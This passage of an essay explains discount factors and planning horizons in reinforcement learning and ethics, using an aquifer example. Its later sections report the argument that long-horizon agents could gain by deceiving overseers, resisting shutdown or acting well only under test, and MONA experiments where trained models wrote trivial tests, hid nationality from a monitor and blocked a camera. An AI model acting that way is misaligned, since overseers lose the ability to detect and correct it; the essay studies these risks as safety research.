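where r₀ is the present step's reward. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts for 10 now, 9 after one step and about 3.5 after ten. The formula for the value of an action changes in only one place, with γ in front of the value of the next state:

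Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

At γ = 0 the machine considers only the present reward, and at γ = 1 it adds up everything in full.

### How far ahead a discount factor looks

Suppose every step brings a reward of 1, and call the discounted total S = 1 + γ + γ² + …. Multiplying S by γ gives the same series without its first term, so S − γS = 1 and S = 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, S is 100, the same as the undiscounted total over 100 steps. Engineers therefore often call 1/(1 − γ) the *effective horizon*.

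For γ = 0.99, the first 100 steps hold only 63% of the total weight, and the machine still counts the rewards after them. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) uses a stricter measure, the number of steps that holds all but a small share ε of the weight. The steps after the first k have a total weight of γᵏ/(1 − γ), a share γᵏ of the whole. The ε-effective horizon is therefore the smallest k for which γᵏ ≤ ε, or ln ε / ln γ rounded up. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, it is 459 steps. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) uses half the weight instead, which gives 69 steps.

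| γ | Steps holding half the weight | 1/(1 − γ) | Steps holding 99% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 10 | 44 |
| 0.95 | 14 | 20 | 90 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 100 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 1,000 | 4,603 |

### The most a cut-off can lose

A planner that discounts often stops after H steps as well, to save computation. If no reward is larger in size than Rmax, the terms it drops add up to at most

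γᴴRmax + γᴴ⁺¹Rmax + … = γᴴ · Rmax / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and rewards of up to 1 per step, the sum can't exceed 100. Stopping after 100 steps can leave out up to 37 of that, and stopping after 459 can leave out just under 1.

A planner can also use the bound to decide when it has looked far enough ahead. The omitted parts of two plans can differ in value by at most twice the bound, so a plan that leads by more than that at the cut-off must also lead in the full discounted sum.

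Without discounting, a cut-off has no such bound. If the district's aquifer never recovered, free pumping would lose 4 units a year forever, and the loss beyond any chosen year would be unlimited. But the bound with discounting only measures how close the machine comes to the discounted total, so a machine can calculate that total perfectly and still choose an action with a much worse undiscounted total.

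### The aquifer with a discount factor

Free pumping beats restriction by 7 units a year for the first ten years, then falls short of it by 7 a year for the next fifty. The two courses tie when the first ten years carry as much weight as the other fifty:

1 − γ¹⁰ = γ¹⁰ − γ⁶⁰

The solution below 1 is γ ≈ 0.935. The machine chooses pumping if γ is lower and restriction if it is higher.

| γ per year | Pump freely | Restrict use | Choice |
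|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 42.5 | 15.0 | Pump |
| 0.90 | 51.3 | 29.9 | Pump |
| 0.935 | 45.0 | 45.3 | Restrict, narrowly |
| 0.95 | 36.0 | 57.2 | Restrict |
| 0.99 | −47.3 | 135.9 | Restrict |
| 1 | −100 | 180 | Restrict |

At the switching point, the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is about 15 years, whereas the machine with a fixed look-ahead chose restriction only when that look-ahead exceeded 20 years. An effective horizon of 15 years is therefore not the same as a 15-year cut-off. A small increase in γ can also mislead in the same way as a slightly longer look-ahead, because pumping's lead grows from 7 units at γ = 0 to 14 at 0.5 and 27.5 at 0.8 before it shrinks.

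Discounting counts permanent damage but gives it little weight. If the pumped aquifer stayed empty forever instead of recovering after year 60, pumping's score at γ = 0.935 would fall by only 1.1 units.

### Why designers discount

Most of the usual reasons for discounting are technical and don't assume that later rewards matter less, although some people also give the discount factor γ a moral interpretation.

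Discounting keeps the sum of future rewards finite. Without it, earning 1 unit a step forever and earning 3 units a step forever both add up to infinity, so the machine can't rank them. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, they are worth 100 and 300.

Discounting also makes the standard algorithms converge. Many of them start with a guess at the value of every state and apply the formula for Q repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest error by γ or less. Reducing the error to 1% of its original size takes at most 44 passes at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 1, this argument no longer guarantees that the error shrinks.

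Discounting also makes estimates less noisy for a machine that learns from experience. If each step's reward varies independently with variance σ², the discounted sum has variance σ²/(1 − γ²), which is about 5σ² at γ = 0.9 and 50σ² at γ = 0.99. An action that affects only the present reward changes the sum by the same amount at either γ, so the machine needs nearly ten times as many trials to detect the effect at the higher γ. Designers sometimes also lower γ because their model's predictions are unreliable.

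Finally, γ can represent a real risk that the process will end. Suppose the process has a constant chance of 1 − γ of ending after each step, with no rewards after that. The chance that it is still running t steps from now is γᵗ, so the expected undiscounted sum of rewards equals the discounted sum. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, mention this as a philosophical justification for discounting.

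Unlike the others, this reason depends on a factual claim. For the aquifer, γ = 0.93 would mean a 7% chance every year that the district ceased to exist, whatever the machine did. If pumping made the district more likely to fail, a constant γ would be wrong, and the designer should model the failure as an absorbing state. Lattimore and Hutter discuss a more general proposal to drop the discount and include all such risks and preferences about timing in the model. They find it elegant, but point out that a separate discount gives the designer a direct way to adjust how short-sighted the machine is.

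### The length of a step

Because γ applies once per step, the time its effective horizon covers depends on how long a step lasts. A robot that acts ten times a second with γ = 0.99 has an effective horizon of 100 steps, or ten seconds. A planner with yearly steps and the same γ has an effective horizon of 100 years. If an engineer speeds the robot up to 100 actions a second without changing γ, its effective horizon falls to one second.

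To keep the weights the same in real time, the engineer has to raise γ to the power of the new step length divided by the old one. For the faster robot, this is 0.99 to the power of 0.1, or about 0.999. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) applies this correction even to a comparison program that it otherwise leaves unadjusted for step length, because without it the program would give later rewards too little weight for a fair comparison. For the aquifer, a yearly γ of 0.935 corresponds to a monthly γ of about 0.994. If the designer switched to monthly steps and kept 0.935, a reward one year away would count for 45% of its value.

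A designer can also choose the horizon in units of time first and then calculate γ from it. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine Mode* (2026) does this for an engine in which combustion waves travel around a ring-shaped chamber. A horizon of 100 time units with steps of 10 units is 10 steps long, so 1/(1 − γ) = 10 and γ = 0.9. Steps of 1 unit would require γ = 0.99. Shorter steps make learning harder because more actions fall within the same period, so it is harder to determine which of them caused a result.

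### Which discounts keep plans stable

Multiplying by the same γ at every step is called *geometric* discounting. Economists and psychologists often describe people's choices with *hyperbolic* discounting, which gives a reward after n steps the weight 1/(1 + κn). A larger κ means steeper discounting. Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later prefer $100 at once to $110 the next day.

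Hyperbolic weights produce this reversal. With κ = 0.2 per day, the distant $110 scores 15.3 and the distant $100 scores 14.3. When the $100 is available today, it scores 100 and the $110 scores 91.7. The preference changes when the $100 is five days away. Someone who discounts geometrically prefers the $110 both times if γ is above 10/11, and the $100 both times if it is below.

A machine is *time-consistent* if it later carries out the plan it makes now, provided it learns nothing new. Let d(k, t) be the weight that the machine gives, at time k, to a reward at time t. Lattimore and Hutter proved that the machine is time-consistent in every environment exactly when, for each k, there is a constant αₖ such that

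d(k, t) = αₖ · d(1, t) for every t from k onwards

Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change which plan scores highest. The relative weights of any two future dates therefore have to stay the same as those dates come closer.

When weights depend only on delay, geometric discounting is the only kind that keeps the relative weight of two rewards the same as time passes, as the economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955. Rewards that are three and four days away today will be two and three days away tomorrow, so their relative weight has to be the same at both pairs of delays. Every extra day of delay therefore has to reduce the weight by the same factor.

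A moving window fails the test. Today the last step inside the window has weight 1 and the step after it has weight 0, but tomorrow both have weight 1. The machine in the repair example kept to its plan anyway, but one in an example from Lattimore and Hutter does not. It can collect a single prize at any time, worth 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. With a window of two steps, the machine plans at every step to wait one more step and then collect, so it waits forever and gets nothing. A machine with γ = 0.9 collects 3/4 at the third step, because waiting for 4/5 would be worth only 0.72.

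Lattimore and Hutter note that chess programs use windows of this kind without much obvious trouble, presumably because few games reward delay in this way. They also proved that the loss from changing plans is at most the sum of the differences between the weights the machine uses at different times. Rounding errors in a geometric discount therefore cause little loss, as does cutting the discount off at a great enough depth.

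In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017), Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues tested several kinds of discounting in simulation. At every step the agent could take 4 points or start on a path that gave 1,000 points after six steps. Over 200 steps, the best policy scored 33,000 points and the short-sighted one scored 792.

With geometric discounting, the agent was short-sighted for γ up to 0.4 and far-sighted from 0.6, and it never departed from its plan. With hyperbolic discounting and κ = 1.8, it planned at each of the 200 steps to take the 4 points once more and then go for the 1,000, but it never went for the 1,000. The other values of κ that Lamont and colleagues tried produced stable behaviour, so an inconsistent discount doesn't always cause trouble. They report far-sighted behaviour for κ above 1.8 and short-sighted behaviour below it, which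 looks reversed, since a larger κ gives later rewards less weight in their formula.

A machine that knows its weights will change can plan around the change. Lattimore and Hutter treat its decisions at different times as moves by different players. In one example, the machine can take 4 points now or continue. By its present weights, the 4 points are worth 8, while continuing could be worth 9 if it later chose patiently. But once its weights change, it will choose an option worth only 5 by its present weights, so it should take the 4 points. This approach doesn't always give a unique answer; in the growing-prize example, it allows the machine to collect at either the first step or the second.

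Weights that depend on a reward's date instead of its delay are time-consistent even if they aren't geometric. A fixed end date is consistent because every reward before that date keeps its full weight until it arrives. *Power* discounting is also consistent. It weights a reward at time t by t raised to a power below −1, such as 1/t², so the horizon grows with the machine's age. With Hutter's closely related weights of 1/(t(t + 1)), half of the remaining weight at age t lies in the next t steps. He compares this with people, who at age k perhaps plan about k years ahead.

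The drawback is that the machine is short-sighted early on. The power-discounting agent that Lamont and colleagues simulated took the small reward for about 100 steps before it began collecting the large one, and it finished with 15,412 points. Some theoretical guarantees also don't cover power discounting. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) extends its results on a general learning agent to other time-consistent weights, but only to those that shrink faster than geometric ones.

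### Average reward and discount factors near 1

A designer can avoid choosing a γ by ranking policies on *average reward*, the total reward divided by the number of steps as that number grows without limit. If the pumped aquifer never recovered, pumping would average −4 and restriction +3, and the first ten years would not affect either average.

Temporary gains and losses, however large, do not affect the average. If the aquifer recovered after year 60 and the district then earned 3 units a year forever, both courses would average 3, even though the district had lost 280 units by pumping. The average may also not exist. In Hutter's example, rewards alternate between runs of ones and runs of zeros, each twice as long as the one before, so the running average swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever.

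An endless horizon can also make a machine wait forever. Suppose a one-off prize grows the longer the machine waits. With any fixed lifetime, the machine does best by collecting the prize at the last step. As the lifetime grows without limit, that step moves further away, and the machine never collects.

Another option is to keep discounting but bring γ close to 1. For the aquifer that recovers, restriction then scores nearly 280 units more than pumping, so the machine's evaluation reflects the temporary loss. In an MDP with finitely many states and actions, some policy, called *Blackwell optimal*, is best for every γ above some threshold below 1. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) explains that the range of γ from 0 to 1 splits into finitely many segments, each with its own best policy. The two courses of action for the aquifer give two segments, which meet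 at about 0.935.

The two approaches are closely linked. If a machine earns 3 units at every step, its discounted total is 3/(1 − γ), and multiplying by 1 − γ gives back the average of 3. For games, *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) states that the discounted value multiplied by 1 − γ approaches the long-run average as γ approaches 1.

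A γ just below 1 can also break ties. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an example with two policies that always answer correctly, one faster on average than the other, and a third that is faster still but sometimes wrong. With no discount, the two accurate policies tie. The faster of them ranks highest when γ is close enough to 1, but if γ is too low, the less reliable policy does.

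To use this method, the designer has to know how close γ must be to 1, which depends on the rewards and probabilities the machine is trying to evaluate. Setting γ extremely high to be safe brings back the slow convergence and the noise. Hutter adds that the policy approached as γ goes to 1 can perform very poorly in some environments, so the designer has to fix a γ below 1 in advance, and there is no obvious way to choose it.

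Any fixed γ is too low for some task. For example, a gambler choosing between two slot machines may stay with the worse one forever, because trying the other means giving up expected reward now for a benefit that comes later. This can happen at any γ below 1, even if the gambler calculates perfectly.

### Tests with different discount factors

Several small experiments from 2026 show how much the choice of γ can matter. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) describes two tasks in which an agent chooses once between left and right. In the "hazard fork", going left gives a reward of 10 at once, while going right gives 0, then 50, then −50. The right branch is worth 50γ − 50γ², which is more than 10 only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. An agent with γ = 0.1 goes left because it gives the 50 little weight, and an agent with γ = 0.9 goes left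 because it gives the later loss nearly as much weight as the gain. An agent with γ = 0.5 goes right and incurs the loss. An agent that looks somewhat further ahead can therefore make a worse choice than one that hardly looks ahead at all.

In their other task, going left still gives a reward of 10, and going right leads to a delayed reward worth 200γ⁴. Samiei and colleagues put the switch from left to right at γ = 0.5, but this formula puts it at about 0.47.

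They also trained agents to collect 40 items scattered over a grid. When the items lay in tight clusters, γ = 0.938 (an effective horizon of about 16 steps) worked best. When the items were more spread out, γ = 0.969 (about 32 steps) worked best. In a different task, with a large prize that disappeared after a time limit, the best horizon was 128 steps. The main measure of success was the undiscounted total reward, yet agents often earned more of it when trained with a γ well below 1. So the γ that trains an agent best needn't reflect how much the designer cares about later rewards.

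*Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs* (Cooper and Velasquez, 2026) compares an ordinary planner with one that also receives a bonus for reducing its uncertainty. Both agents can give up some reward to make observations before they commit to an answer. In a diagnosis task, the agent had to identify which of four conditions was present, using two tests that were each right 80% of the time. In an inspection task, it had to find the best of four options. The table gives the share of 500 trials in which each agent chose correctly.

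| γ | Diagnosis, with bonus | Diagnosis, ordinary | Inspection, with bonus | Inspection, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 86.4% | 88.0% | 59.2% | 64.0% |
| 0.95 | 89.2% | 88.2% | 60.4% | 63.4% |
| 0.99 | 97.2% | 90.2% | 85.6% | 63.6% |
| 1.00 | 97.4% | 89.6% | 86.2% | 70.0% |

At γ = 0.9, the bonus did not help in either task. At γ = 0.99, it raised accuracy by 7 percentage points in diagnosis and 22 in inspection, and the agent made about five inspections instead of two. Cooper and Velasquez explain that stronger discounting makes the effective horizon too short for the number of observations the agent needs. In the inspection task, a correct choice earns a reward of 10 and each inspection subtracts 0.5. Each additional inspection also delays the choice, which reduces the value of a correct one by 1 at γ = 0.9 and by 0.1 at γ = 0.99.

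Higher accuracy didn't always raise the overall score much. In diagnosis at γ = 0.99, the agent with the bonus ran about ten tests and the ordinary planner about six, but their average scores after penalties were almost equal, at −1.56 and −1.65. In the inspection task, the bonus raised the score from 5.53 to 6.23. In a third task, which offered only one kind of observation, both agents were right at least 99% of the time at every γ. The paper's main text describes performance as robust to the discount factor, which fits the third task but not the other two.

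## The end of a training episode as a horizon

The planners described so far calculate the consequences of an action before choosing it. A system trained by reinforcement learning may not do this when it acts. During training, its developers let it try things, score the results, and adjust it so that choices that led to high scores become more likely. Nothing that happens after an episode has ended and been scored can change its score, so the end of the episode works as a horizon, even if nobody chose it for that purpose.

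### How a language model gets its score

A large language model produces text one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It first learns to predict existing text, most of it written by people. Many developers then train it further by reinforcement learning, which repeats four steps:

1. The developer gives the model a prompt, such as a maths problem.
2. The model writes a response, or works through a task by using software tools and reading what each one returns.
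3. The episode ends, and a program, a human rater or another model scores it.
4. An algorithm adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to produce the tokens in the better attempts.

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes text generation as a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the reward is usually zero until the end. The episode ends when the model produces an end-of-response token or the response reaches a maximum length. For tasks that involve tools, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) counts a whole turn, which may contain many tokens, as one action.

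In an example from *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a model has to move a wake-up alarm earlier and switch off the other alarms. The attempt ends when the model declares the task finished or reaches a turn limit. A program then checks the alarms and scores the attempt 1 if everything is right and 0 otherwise.

GRPO, a common algorithm, compares several attempts at the same task. It takes each attempt's score, subtracts the group's average and divides by the standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Every token in an attempt receives that attempt's number, and the algorithm makes tokens with positive numbers more likely. If all eight attempts fail, the numbers are all zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

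This calculation doesn't include later events. Suppose the model also deleted a calendar entry that the user would need the following week. If no check covered the calendar, the attempt would still score 1.

### Full weight until the end, then none

Most recipes set the discount factor γ to 1. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) does so in its main setup, which allows up to 2,048 tokens for the prompt and 14,336 for the response. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) also uses γ = 1. Yang and colleagues explain that this is possible because episodes are finite, so the sum of rewards can't become infinite.

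*Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) gives another reason, which is to avoid penalising long responses. When each token counts as a step, even with γ = 0.999, a reward at the end of a 14,336-token response would count at the first token for less than a millionth of its full value.

Some training recipes do discount. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) uses γ = 0.98 and reports 88.1% accuracy on a set of school maths problems, compared with 87.1% at γ = 1. Training on tool use often discounts by the turn instead of the token, and the evidence there conflicts. *GAGPO* (2026) uses γ = 0.95 on simulated household tasks and finds that success drops substantially at γ = 1, which it attributes to noisier estimates over long stretches.

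Ma and colleagues found the opposite on tasks that span several apps. Discounting shortened the model's attempts and made it fail more of the hard tasks, and γ = 1 did better at all three model sizes tested. At γ = 0.95, a success on turn 20 counts for 38% of its value at the first turn, and one on turn 40 counts for 14%, so the model has a reason to prefer tasks and methods that finish quickly. The two studies used different tasks and algorithms, so they don't establish which γ is best in general.

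All these choices affect only the weights inside an episode. If the episode ends at step T, then with γ = 1 the weight of a reward at step t is

d(t) = 1 for t ≤ T, and d(t) = 0 for t > T

Training with γ = 1 can therefore produce a more short-sighted machine than training with a discount. If the aquifer machine learned from ten-year episodes with γ = 1, it would learn to pump freely, whereas over the full 60 years, restricting pumping scores higher even with γ = 0.95. More training on ten-year episodes wouldn't correct the mistake, because pumping freely earns the higher score in them.

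The end of an episode gets closer with every step, unlike the end of a moving window, so it doesn't lead a model to keep postponing the work as in the repair example. But a model that can declare its task finished has some control over when the episode ends. If its changes would cause an error on turn 30, it can avoid any penalty for that error by finishing on turn 12.

### What training rewards and what the model aims at

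The length of an episode doesn't by itself show how far ahead the trained model looks.

One reason is that a score can include a forecast. A rater who compares two answers about pension savings may prefer the one that would leave the user better off in thirty years. The forecast then serves as a terminal value, and the later years count as far as the rater can foresee them. What actually happens to the savings never affects the training. If the rater prefers bad advice because it sounds reassuring, the model learns to give reassuring advice.

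A model can also generalise beyond the episode. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, but different aims can produce the same behaviour. A model that aims only to pass today's tests and a model that aims to write software that will work for years may both write code that passes, and so receive the same score. Most language models have also learned from a great deal of text in which people make long-term plans. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) note in *MONA* that training on immediate reward alone can still produce a system that acts over longer periods, much as training to predict one token at a time produces coherent paragraphs.

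Short episodes therefore don't imply that a model must be short-sighted. Experiments on the trained model are needed to find out how far ahead it looks.

### The case against long-term planners

Some researchers want to shorten horizons as a safety measure. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues argue that systems that plan over long horizons far more effectively than people pose particular risks. They call these systems *long-term planning agents*. The host of the Center for AI Policy Podcast, interviewing lead author Michael Cohen in 2024, gave the article's definition of such an agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon.

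The argument begins with an agent that maximises its reward and people who can withhold it. If the agent is capable enough, it can expect more reward by removing the people's control. Deceiving them or preventing them from switching it off may help.

The horizon matters because taking control usually means earning less at first. Suppose an agent earns 1 unit per step and expects people to switch it off after 50 steps. It could prevent this with certainty by spending the first 20 steps taking control, during which it would earn nothing. If its horizon is H steps, where H is more than 50, cooperating earns 50 units and taking control earns H − 20, so taking control is better only if H is greater than 70. With a horizon of 1,000 steps, taking control earns 980 units, compared with 50 for cooperating.

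Cohen and colleagues also argue that tests are unlikely to reveal the danger. Testers can't safely give a very capable agent a real opportunity to escape, because it might succeed. If they give it a fake opportunity and it recognises the test, it has a reason to behave well until deployment. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

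This argument depends on the system maximising reward over the long run. In the interview, Cohen described the language models of 2024 as weak reinforcement learners whose strength came from imitating human text. That is less reassuring now that, according to Yang and colleagues, reinforcement learning has become central to the later stages of training. Cohen also accepted that some long-term planners could be harmless or even "magnificent", and that a ban would prohibit some of them. He still supports a ban because, he argues, nobody yet knows how to build the safe ones.

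An earlier proposal, *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) by Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter, describes an agent in a sealed room with a human operator, who has to end the episode before the door will open. Any plan to gain power outside the room could succeed only after the episode's rewards were final, so it would be useless to an agent that cared only about those rewards.

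The agent also has to believe that events outside cannot change its reward. It learns its own model of the world, and a faulty model might predict that they can. The paper argues that the model becomes accurate with experience, so the paper's reassurance applies only once the agent has learned enough.

### Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed a method that doesn't require a sealed room. They wanted to prevent *reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high score in a way its designers wouldn't want. They were especially concerned with hacks that take several steps, such as disabling a check and later exploiting its absence.

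In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early action gets credit for the rewards that follow it. *Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval*, or MONA, removes that credit. Training selects the action a in state s that maximises

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's judgement of how much the action improves future prospects. The optimisation has a horizon of one step, the same as setting γ to 0, but the overseer can think as far ahead as they like. The overseer's judgement thus serves as a terminal value. If it were perfect, MONA would find the best policy for the whole task.

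An action that prepares a later trick gets no credit when the trick succeeds. Training reinforces the action only if it earns an immediate reward or the overseer thinks it is a good idea. The overseer doesn't have to detect the trick for this to work.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three artificial settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program, which it had to run against its own tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, so it scored highly with programs that failed a better set of tests. With MONA, its training score was lower but its programs were better. Both methods used the same rewards, but MONA didn't pass the reward for the program back to the step in which the model wrote the tests.

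In another setting, a language model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it based only on the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described the finances of an English applicant more negatively than those of an otherwise identical Welsh one, and a monitor for mentions of nationality detected almost none. With MONA, the model did about as well as possible without using nationality.

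The remaining setting was a simple grid in which an agent had to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. Agents with longer optimisation horizons learned to block the camera so they could score with both, but the agent with a one-step horizon didn't.

These results show that MONA can work, but the language-model tasks had only two steps and the grid was a toy environment. The researchers also tried an auction with two bidding agents, where they expected ordinary training to produce collusion. Collusion never became stable under either method, so they treated the result as inconclusive.

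The source of the approval mattered a great deal. In one version of the loan task, the researchers let a fixed copy of the model finish each decision and used the result as the approval. The hidden signals came back because the model learned to influence the copy. MONA also can't prevent one-step hacks. In the programming task, for example, the model could still write a program that listed the answers its tests expected. An agent also still has an incentive to make its present action look better to the overseer than it is.

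### What a short horizon gives up

The obvious objection is that short-sighted systems are less useful. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought it was a blunder and only later saw that it was brilliant. An overseer would probably have disapproved of it, so a system trained with MONA would have had difficulty finding it. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' reward hacking.

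A designer can compromise by having the agent optimise over a few steps before relying on approval. In the grid task, the agent needed a longer horizon when the approval was noisy, and for some horizons it performed well without blocking the camera. But an extra step doesn't always make the agent more capable and slightly riskier. In one of the paper's examples, the agent's total reward falls from 91 to −91 when it optimises two steps ahead instead of one.

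Competition makes the loss of usefulness harder to accept. Cohen conceded in the interview that his boxed agent would be inconvenient for some economic uses. The abstract of his later talk, *The loss of control of AI* (Cohen, 2026), lists short horizons among several solutions that all seem to make a system less capable. He concludes that countries will need to coordinate, since developers who adopt such limits could otherwise lose out to those who don't.

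A short horizon may also fail to make an agent safe if the agent can do a lot within it. The example with a threshold of 70 steps assumed that the agent needed 20 steps without reward to take control. If it needed only one, the threshold would fall to 51. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise making steps small enough that the agent can't do unacceptable harm in a single step. They expect this to be difficult with systems far more capable than people.

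The most relevant objection for evaluating consequences is that a short horizon removes the reason to avoid later harm along with the reason to seek later power. An aquifer machine that counted only the present year would gain nothing by resisting a shutdown planned for year 5. It would also pump freely, because the aquifer would run dry beyond its horizon. Cohen and colleagues give a reason to fear agents that care about the distant future, but they don't show that agents indifferent to it would leave water for later years.

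MONA can fill this gap only to the extent that the overseer foresees the consequences. An overseer who understood what would happen after year 10 could approve of restricting pumping, and the machine would learn to do so, but one who overlooked it would approve of pumping every year. Basing approval on what later happened to the aquifer could correct the oversight, but it would also give the machine a reason to manipulate those results, which is the incentive MONA was designed to remove.

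## Pure time discounting in ethics

Someone who can foresee what will happen to the aquifer after year 10 still has to decide how much that matters. Economists and philosophers have argued about such questions for more than a century, recently mostly about climate policy.

### Why a later benefit might count for less

Suppose restricting pumping now would give the district an extra £1 million worth of water in 40 years. People might value this at less than £1 million today for several reasons. The district may be richer by then, so an extra pound would do less for its people. The forecast may be wrong, and the water may never arrive. Everyone may have died or moved away. Finally, some people may think a benefit matters less simply because it comes later.

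Economists call that last attitude *pure time preference*. A person has it if they would give the welfare of the people who receive the water less weight than ours even if the water were certain to arrive and those people were certain to exist and be no richer than we are.

The wealth-based reason for discounting applies to money and goods but not to welfare itself. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) point out in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* that an extra pound does less for someone who already has many, but joy and sadness don't lose value in this way.

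### The Ramsey rule

Economists usually set the discount rate with a formula that goes back to the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey in 1928:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the *social discount rate*, the lowest yearly return at which society should give up some consumption now for more later. Consumption includes goods such as health and leisure as well as things people buy. The rate of pure time preference is δ, the yearly rate at which the weight on welfare itself falls. The growth rate of consumption per person is g, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. For someone with twice as much to spend, an extra pound does half as much good if η = 1 and a quarter as much if η = 2.

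To derive the rule, let consumption grow from c₀ today to c₀ · e^(gt) after t years. An extra unit of consumption at that point does e^(−ηgt) times as much good as one today, because people are richer. Pure time preference multiplies this by e^(−δt), giving a weight of e^(−(δ + ηg)t), which falls at the rate δ + ηg. If people become poorer, g is negative and the ηg term raises the weight on later consumption.

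One way to choose η is to imagine transferring money from a person with £50,000 to a person with £20,000, and to ask how much of it could be lost on the way before the transfer stopped being worthwhile. Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, calculates that accepting a loss of up to 60% implies η = 1. A limit of 40% implies an η of about 0.55.

### Stern, Nordhaus and the experts

The economist Nicholas Stern, who reviewed the economics of climate change for the British government, used δ = 0.1%, g = 1.3% and η = 1, which give r = 1.4%. For the economist William Nordhaus, Greaves lists δ = 1%, g = 2% and η = 2, which give r = 5%. Preventing £1,000 of damage in 100 years is worth about £249 today at Stern's rate and under £8 at Nordhaus's. Greaves attributes their disagreement over how much to spend on climate change almost entirely to the difference between their discount rates. On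 her figures, though, only a quarter of that difference comes from δ, and the rest comes from g and η.

Mogensen's *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?* gives Nordhaus's δ as 1.5%. The table shows how much weight a person's welfare receives under different values of δ, before any adjustment for wealth.

| δ per year | Source of the value | Weight after 100 years | Weight after 500 years |
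|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Stern | 90% | 61% |
| 0.5% | UK government | 61% | 8% |
| 1.5% | Nordhaus | 23% | 0.06% |

At the 1% that Greaves lists, 37% would remain after 100 years.

The British government took its 0.5% from the median answer in a survey of experts, according to Oxera's *A formula for success* (2020). A median doesn't show how widely the experts disagreed, or whether they were answering as economists or as moralists. Martin Weitzman had earlier surveyed 2,160 economists, but he asked for the overall discount rate, so their answers combined δ with views about growth and η.

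Surveys of the public give conflicting results on whether later deaths matter less. *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations* (Lloyd 2021) reviews a 2003 study by Shane Frederick in which 64% of respondents judged a death from pollution in 100 years to be as bad as one next year. But when Frederick asked how many lives a programme would have to save in 100 years to match 100 lives saved this year, the median answer was 324, which implies a discount rate of about 1.2% a year. Frederick suspected that this question itself suggested discounting, and that some respondents doubted the later lives would be saved.

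### The case for treating all times alike

Most moral philosophers think that δ should be zero, apart from any allowance for risk. Henry Sidgwick held this view in the nineteenth century, and Ramsey called pure time preference "ethically indefensible". John Rawls, one of utilitarianism's best-known critics, also rejected pure time preference, although Nordhaus attributed Stern's position to British utilitarianism.

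The basic argument against pure time discounting is that a person's welfare matters equally whenever it occurs. Curing a headache does the same good in any year if the person and the circumstances are the same. Greaves and colleagues ask us to choose between saving one person from torture in ten years and saving two people from it in a hundred years. They think we clearly should save the two, but any pure discount rate (δ) above about 0.77% a year favours saving the one.

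The economist Tyler Cowen adds an argument from the *Pareto principle*, which ranks an outcome higher if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Suppose Sarah could be born in this century or the next, perhaps from a frozen embryo, and would have a slightly better life in the next. If nobody else's welfare changes, the principle ranks the later birth higher, but discounting can rank it lower.

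Discounting also makes the importance of an event depend on when someone evaluates it. The philosopher John Broome imagines people before Caesar's wars comparing those wars with the two World Wars. At a discount rate of 1.5% a year, one death in their own time would outweigh eight trillion deaths 2,000 years later. People alive after both sets of wars would find this absurd, and the earlier people could have predicted that reaction.

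Defenders of impartiality usually compare distance in time with distance in space. We don't think that pain matters less because the person suffering is 10,000 kilometres away, so they ask why a distance of 100 years should be different. Cowen and Derek Parfit developed this case in 1992. In *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, Riedener tests whether time itself matters. Suppose the universe will freeze at midnight for a thousand years and then continue, without anyone noticing. You would have just as much reason to buy your partner a present for their birthday "tomorrow", even though it is now a thousand years away.

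### Partiality towards nearer generations

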